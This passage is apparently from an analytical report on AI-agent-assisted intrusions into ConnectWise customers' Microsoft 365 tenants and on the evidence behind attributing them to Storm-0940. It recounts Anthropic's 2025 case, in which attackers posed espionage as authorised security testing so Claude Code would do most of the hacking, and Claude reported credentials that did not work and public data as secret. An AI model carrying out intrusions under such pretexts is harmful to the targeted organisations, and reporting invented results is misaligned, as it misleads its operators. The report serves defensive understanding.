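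The starting point of "initial targeting" is also unclear. It could be the first scan of an organisation, the first password guess or the first use of a stolen credential. An attacker who already holds an application credential with wide permissions has done most of the work of the intrusion before the timing starts.

Three hours is fast, but human attackers have moved at similar speeds. CrowdStrike calculated that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first machine they controlled to another. CrowdStrike starts its measurement later than Microsoft does and ends it at a different point, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the 48-minute average shows that in many attacks before ARTEX existed, defenders had less than an hour before intruders reached a second machine.

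In another case, described in the November analysis, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for application secrets to taking data from a company's store of cloud keys. Microsoft does not attribute that theft to the ConnectWise operation. An agent is more useful for this kind of work than for a sweep of identical sign-ins, because searching through code, recognising a usable secret and working out what it opens vary from one company to the next.

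### Whether speed made the difference

Microsoft argued in October that the pace of the attack left defenders "little time to detect and respond". In November it added that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and by default does nothing to hide its activity. Its bursts of varied requests, quick retries and sudden jumps from one stage to the next stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that such frameworks in general "trade stealth for speed", but warned that this could change when developers build stealthier ones.

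These points are compatible, but they apply to different parts of the attack. The password guessing was easy to notice, and an automatic defence stopped it without anyone having to react. The attempts in the ConnectWise sweep were mostly spread across tenants, so Microsoft could see thousands of them from a few addresses, while Alder would have seen a single sign-in by a backup service it already trusted, from an unfamiliar address, in a log that administrators rarely open.

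Microsoft's argument about time is convincing for the part of the attack inside a tenant. Five minutes is too short for a small MSP to notice a new Global Administrator, recognize the change as hostile and undo it, so only an automatic response would have been quick enough.

Speed made little difference to the sweep as a whole. ConnectWise shut off the application's access about 47 hours after the first sign-in that Huntress timed. Someone entering one tenant a minute by hand, without a break, would have got through 2,250 tenants in 37.5 hours, before the shutdown. An ordinary script would also have let the attackers test trusted connections at the "machine speed" that ConnectWise attributed to AI.

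ARTEX probably helped Storm-0940 mainly by saving labour. The FBI emphasised that the framework lets people with little technical skill run complicated attacks, but that matters more for newcomers than for a group active since 2021. An experienced group can leave agents to examine hundreds of organisations at once, each with different systems, and have its own people review what the agents find. Microsoft said this lets attackers "scale their operations exponentially". The company has not published how many organisations Storm-0940 attacked in a typical month before the group adopted ARTEX, so nobody outside Microsoft can measure the increase.

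Attackers' use of agents also gives defenders some new options. Microsoft recommends decoys, including false evidence of success that leads an agent to conclude it has met its objective and can stop. It reported less attack traffic where it used such measures. A fixed script would ignore most of these decoys because it doesn't interpret what it finds.

### A comparison with the 2025 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a much fuller account of an AI-assisted attack. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Its operators had presented the work to the model as authorised security testing.

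Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and choosing which data to take. Claude also made things up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

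The group relied mainly on common penetration-testing tools, much as ARTEX does. The AI's speed caused confusion in that case too. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic could estimate the division of work because the attackers used its service, where it could read their instructions and the model's replies. Microsoft saw the ConnectWise attack mostly through sign-ins and changes in customers' tenants. If Storm-0940 ran its agents on a model hosted on its own computers, no AI company has a record of the instructions the group gave them.

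## Why Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940

Microsoft claims that the same attacker guessed passwords in mid-October and used ConnectWise's stolen credentials, that this attacker was Storm-0940, and that Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese state. The public evidence for the first claim is good and comes from two companies. There is much less public evidence for the other two.

### Whether one attacker was behind both operations

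Microsoft's main public evidence concerns IP addresses. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft wrote that after taking control of ConnectWise's application identities, the attackers "continued to use the same IP range" to sign in to customers' tenants. An IP range is a block of neighbouring internet addresses, often owned by one hosting provider. A shared range would be weak evidence by itself, because a provider rents neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

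According to Help Net Security, Huntress found that the main sweep came from the same single IP address as the password guessing at four law firms on the previous two days. It is much more likely that one attacker kept using the address than that two attackers shared a rented server or the provider reassigned the address overnight, especially as both operations targeted Microsoft 365.

Huntress published its evidence before Microsoft named anyone, so it can't have selected that evidence to fit Microsoft's conclusion. But the two companies' evidence isn't fully independent, because both worked from sign-ins recorded by Microsoft's identity system.

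The shared address doesn't show who stole the credentials, and nobody has published evidence connecting the address to the theft. Storm-0940 could have received the credentials from somebody else, as it did with passwords in earlier attacks.

### Why Microsoft identifies the attacker as Storm-0940

Microsoft said the password guessing came from Storm-0940's infrastructure, according to The Vanguard USA. If so, the shared addresses also connect the group to the ConnectWise sign-ins. The rest of the attribution depends on those servers belonging to Storm-0940, but the news reports that quote Microsoft's post don't explain why Microsoft attributes them to the group.

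The attackers' methods match Microsoft's description of Storm-0940, but those methods are common. Many groups guess passwords, and in May Storm-2949 also tried to add a credential to an application.

The choice of targets is slightly better evidence, though other espionage groups want the same information. In 2024 Microsoft listed law firms and think tanks among Storm-0940's usual targets, and in October 2026 Huntress saw attempts on four law firms and on organisations that work on policy and national security. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda, the group CrowdStrike caught using ARTEX, has targeted governments and think tanks in Europe and North America since 2021. That description would fit Storm-0940 almost as well, but CrowdStrike considers Vapor Panda's campaign separate from the activity Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940.

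Microsoft probably has evidence it hasn't published. It may have seen the same servers in the group's September attacks, for example, or found familiar tools in a victim's systems. Security companies often withhold such details because attackers could use them to avoid being identified again. That is a reasonable explanation for the gap in the published evidence, but outsiders still have to rely on Microsoft's judgement.

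The reports quote Microsoft as assessing that Storm-0940 was responsible, but they don't give its level of confidence. Amazon expressed moderate confidence when it attributed other ARTEX activity to several groups connected with China, The Vanguard USA reported.

### Why ARTEX doesn't identify the attacker

Anyone could download ARTEX until October 8, and copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, so there were probably far fewer operators than machines. The other 815 or so installations looked distinct, though some operators may have been legitimate testers.

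The known attackers have little in common. Microsoft's November list includes the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China, not a confirmed state group, probably carried out the attacks on South Korean banks.

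ARTEX's Chinese origins don't establish the nationality of its users either, since the North Korean groups could use the same software and the same Chinese language models. The interface is in English by default, with Mandarin, Korean, Spanish and Japanese as options.

Traces of the same unusual, customised copy of ARTEX in two attacks would be more informative, because they would suggest that the same operator was behind both. The news reports describe no such match for Storm-0940.

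### What the name "Storm-0940" means

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather. Typhoon indicates China, Sleet indicates North Korea, and Tempest indicates a group that attacks for money. In its naming guide, Microsoft describes "Storm" with a four-digit number as a temporary label for new or poorly understood activity. Once it has high confidence about "the origin or identity of the actor", it replaces the label or merges the group into one it already knows. According to The Record, Microsoft wants to understand a group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motivation before giving it a full name.

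Microsoft can identify a group's country of origin before giving it a permanent name. A 2025 version of the guide lists China as the origin of Storm-0062 and Storm-1849, although neither had a Typhoon name. Storm-0919 did receive one, Flax Typhoon. Microsoft could therefore be confident that Storm-0940 is Chinese but unsure whether it is a separate group or part of another one it tracks.

Microsoft seems to have some unanswered questions about Storm-0940. The group still had its temporary name in November 2026, more than two years after Microsoft published a detailed report on the group's activities.

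Other security companies have their own names for groups, and one of these, UNC7017, caused confusion in October. Capstone Technologies Group, an IT company in Ohio, published an article titled *UNC7017 Uses Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In*. But the article explains that the label belongs to a separate investigation by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and that no published research links the two cases.

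UNC7017 is Google's name for whoever tampered with the update system of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program for Windows, between April and July. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026), written by the researchers who first detected that attack, uses the name the same way. Google has not linked UNC7017 to any country or known group, according to *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (Help Net Security, 2026). The AOMEI and ConnectWise attacks both involved backup software and made the news in the same week, which may explain the mistake.

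### The group's record before 2026

In October 2024 Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 had been active since at least 2021. It targeted organisations in North America and Europe, including think tanks, governments, non-governmental organisations, law firms and the defence industry. It got in by guessing passwords or through software and devices exposed to the internet.

Storm-0940 also used passwords gathered through a network of hijacked devices that Microsoft calls CovertNetwork-1658. The network's operators, whom Microsoft believes to be in China, exploited a flaw in home and small-office routers, mostly made by TP-Link. They installed a back door on each router and relayed their password guesses through it. The guesses therefore appeared to come from thousands of unrelated internet connections.

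The network contained about 8,000 devices on average, and about a fifth of them were guessing passwords at any one time. In about 80% of cases, it tried each account only once a day. Most organisations look for repeated failures on one account or many attempts from one address, and this traffic produced neither.

Storm-0940 sometimes used a stolen password on the same day the network obtained it. Microsoft took this quick handover as evidence of a "likely close working relationship" between the group and the network's operators. But it did not treat them as the same people, and it believed several Chinese groups used passwords from the network.

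Some later accounts treat Storm-0940 and the network CovertNetwork-1658 as the same thing. Infosecurity Magazine's article on Censys's findings describes Storm-0940 as "also known as CovertNetwork-1658 or ORB07". Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, also lists the network as another name for the group in its entry *Storm-0940*, though its description treats them as separate. Microsoft still gave CovertNetwork-1658 its own entry, as a covert network, in its April 2026 list of names. Anyone who confuses the two could blame Storm-0940 for attacks by other groups that used the network's passwords.

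The password guessing of October 2026 was far more conspicuous, averaging more than 90 attempts per account per day. At the four law firms, it came from a commercial hosting provider, which is easier to recognise as a source of attacks than a hijacked router.

Several things could explain such a change. The network's operators were the patient ones in 2024, so patience may not have been Storm-0940's own habit. Use of the original network also fell sharply after the security companies Sekoia and Team Cymru described it in the summer of 2024, and the group may have lost a supply of passwords. ARTEX then made it easier to attack many organisations quickly.

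For these reasons, it would be unwise to reject the attribution just because the method changed. But they don't support the attribution either, because a different group that had never tried to avoid detection would have left the same records. If the attack had used the hijacked routers and the one-guess-a-day pattern, its link to the 2024 attacks would have been stronger, though still not conclusive, because other groups used passwords from the same network.

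### State-aligned, state-sponsored and state-directed

Security companies don't use the terms "state-aligned", "state-sponsored" and "state-directed" consistently, but they can describe different relationships. A state-aligned group acts in ways that serve a government's interests, whether or not the government has any part in its work. A state-sponsored group receives government support, such as money, tools or protection. A state-directed group has its targets chosen or its operations ordered by officials.

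One group can move between these categories. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to government agencies. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into systems on the agencies' orders, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies what it had stolen. A victim's logs might look the same in both cases.

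Microsoft calls Storm-0940 "China-state aligned". The public evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. The group's targets hold information useful to a government, and it worked closely with a password-stealing network whose operators Microsoft says are in China. In its 2024 report, Microsoft called the group a Chinese threat actor and treated its activity as nation-state activity. Neither that report nor the reports on the October 2026 attack name an agency that gave the group orders or money.

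The phrase still seems to mean more than a location. When Microsoft described attacks on SharePoint servers in July 2025, it called two groups "named Chinese nation-state actors" but called a third, Storm-2603, only "China-based". A criminal gang in China would be "China-based" too, but wouldn't normally count as state-aligned.

Microsoft itself contributed to the confusion by referring to a "nation-state campaign" in the title of its October post. The term is less contradictory than it looks, because Microsoft's naming guide defines nation-state actors as those "acting on behalf of or directed by a nation/state-aligned program", which covers more than government employees. But few readers of the headline will know that definition, and most will probably take "nation-state" to mean that the Chinese government carried out the attack.

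News reports often switched between the terms. Kapko called Storm-0940 "China-state aligned" in one paragraph and a "nation-state group" two paragraphs later. Infosecurity Magazine used "Chinese State Actor" in its headline and "China-aligned" further down. Infobae described the group as aligned with the Chinese state and, two paragraphs later, as a Chinese state actor. The first version of a Reuters report, carried by CNA, called the hackers only "Chinese-linked". Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack* later called them "state-aligned", which is closer to Microsoft's wording.

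Microsoft's November post, as quoted by Help Net Security, listed Storm-0940 among "both state-sponsored and financially motivated threat actors" without specifying which groups were which. Microsoft presumably counted Storm-0940 as state-sponsored, since it had called the group state-aligned a month earlier. Infosecurity Magazine described all the groups on the list as Chinese or North Korean state groups.

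### How ConnectWise and China responded

ConnectWise accepted the attribution cautiously. On October 21 it wrote that "it appears that a China state-aligned group was responsible", based on evidence available to it, "including threat intelligence shared by Microsoft". That sentence does not name Storm-0940. ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, used the same words in a statement.

ConnectWise's agreement with Microsoft doesn't independently confirm the attribution, because ConnectWise relied partly on Microsoft's intelligence and did not publish its own evidence. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* could suggest otherwise, since it reports that Microsoft's findings and the evidence ConnectWise had reviewed "pointed to the same conclusion". ConnectWise also had an interest in accepting the attribution, because customers may be more forgiving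 of a supplier that lost its credentials to a foreign state than of one that lost them to ordinary criminals.

China's embassy in Washington replied that the country "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law" and objected to "smears and attacks against China under the excuse of cybersecurity issues". NDTV Profit put this under the heading "China Denies Involvement", but in the quoted remarks the embassy didn't mention ConnectWise or Storm-0940, or dispute any particular piece of evidence.

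The Chinese Foreign Ministry had made a similar statement about ARTEX earlier in October, before Microsoft named Storm-0940. *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that spokesperson Mao Ning dismissed CrowdStrike's findings on the South Korean bank attacks and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. Those remarks concerned the bank attacks and were not a response to the ConnectWise attack.

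### Attribution by governments and other companies

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly attributed the ConnectWise attack to anyone. The FBI came closest in its November 13 alert, but it attributed the misuse of ARTEX in general to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA did not report that the FBI held any group or country responsible for the ConnectWise attack.

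Other security companies have not independently confirmed the group's identity either. Huntress called the attacker unknown in October, as iTnews reported, and later supported only Microsoft's account of the method. CrowdStrike mentioned Storm-0940 only to distinguish it from Vapor Panda and left the attribution to Microsoft.

Governments often take longer than companies to name an attacker, so their silence is not much evidence against Microsoft's attribution. In March 2021 Microsoft attributed attacks on its Exchange mail servers to a group it considered sponsored by the Chinese state. In July, more than four months later, the United States and its allies publicly attributed them to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.
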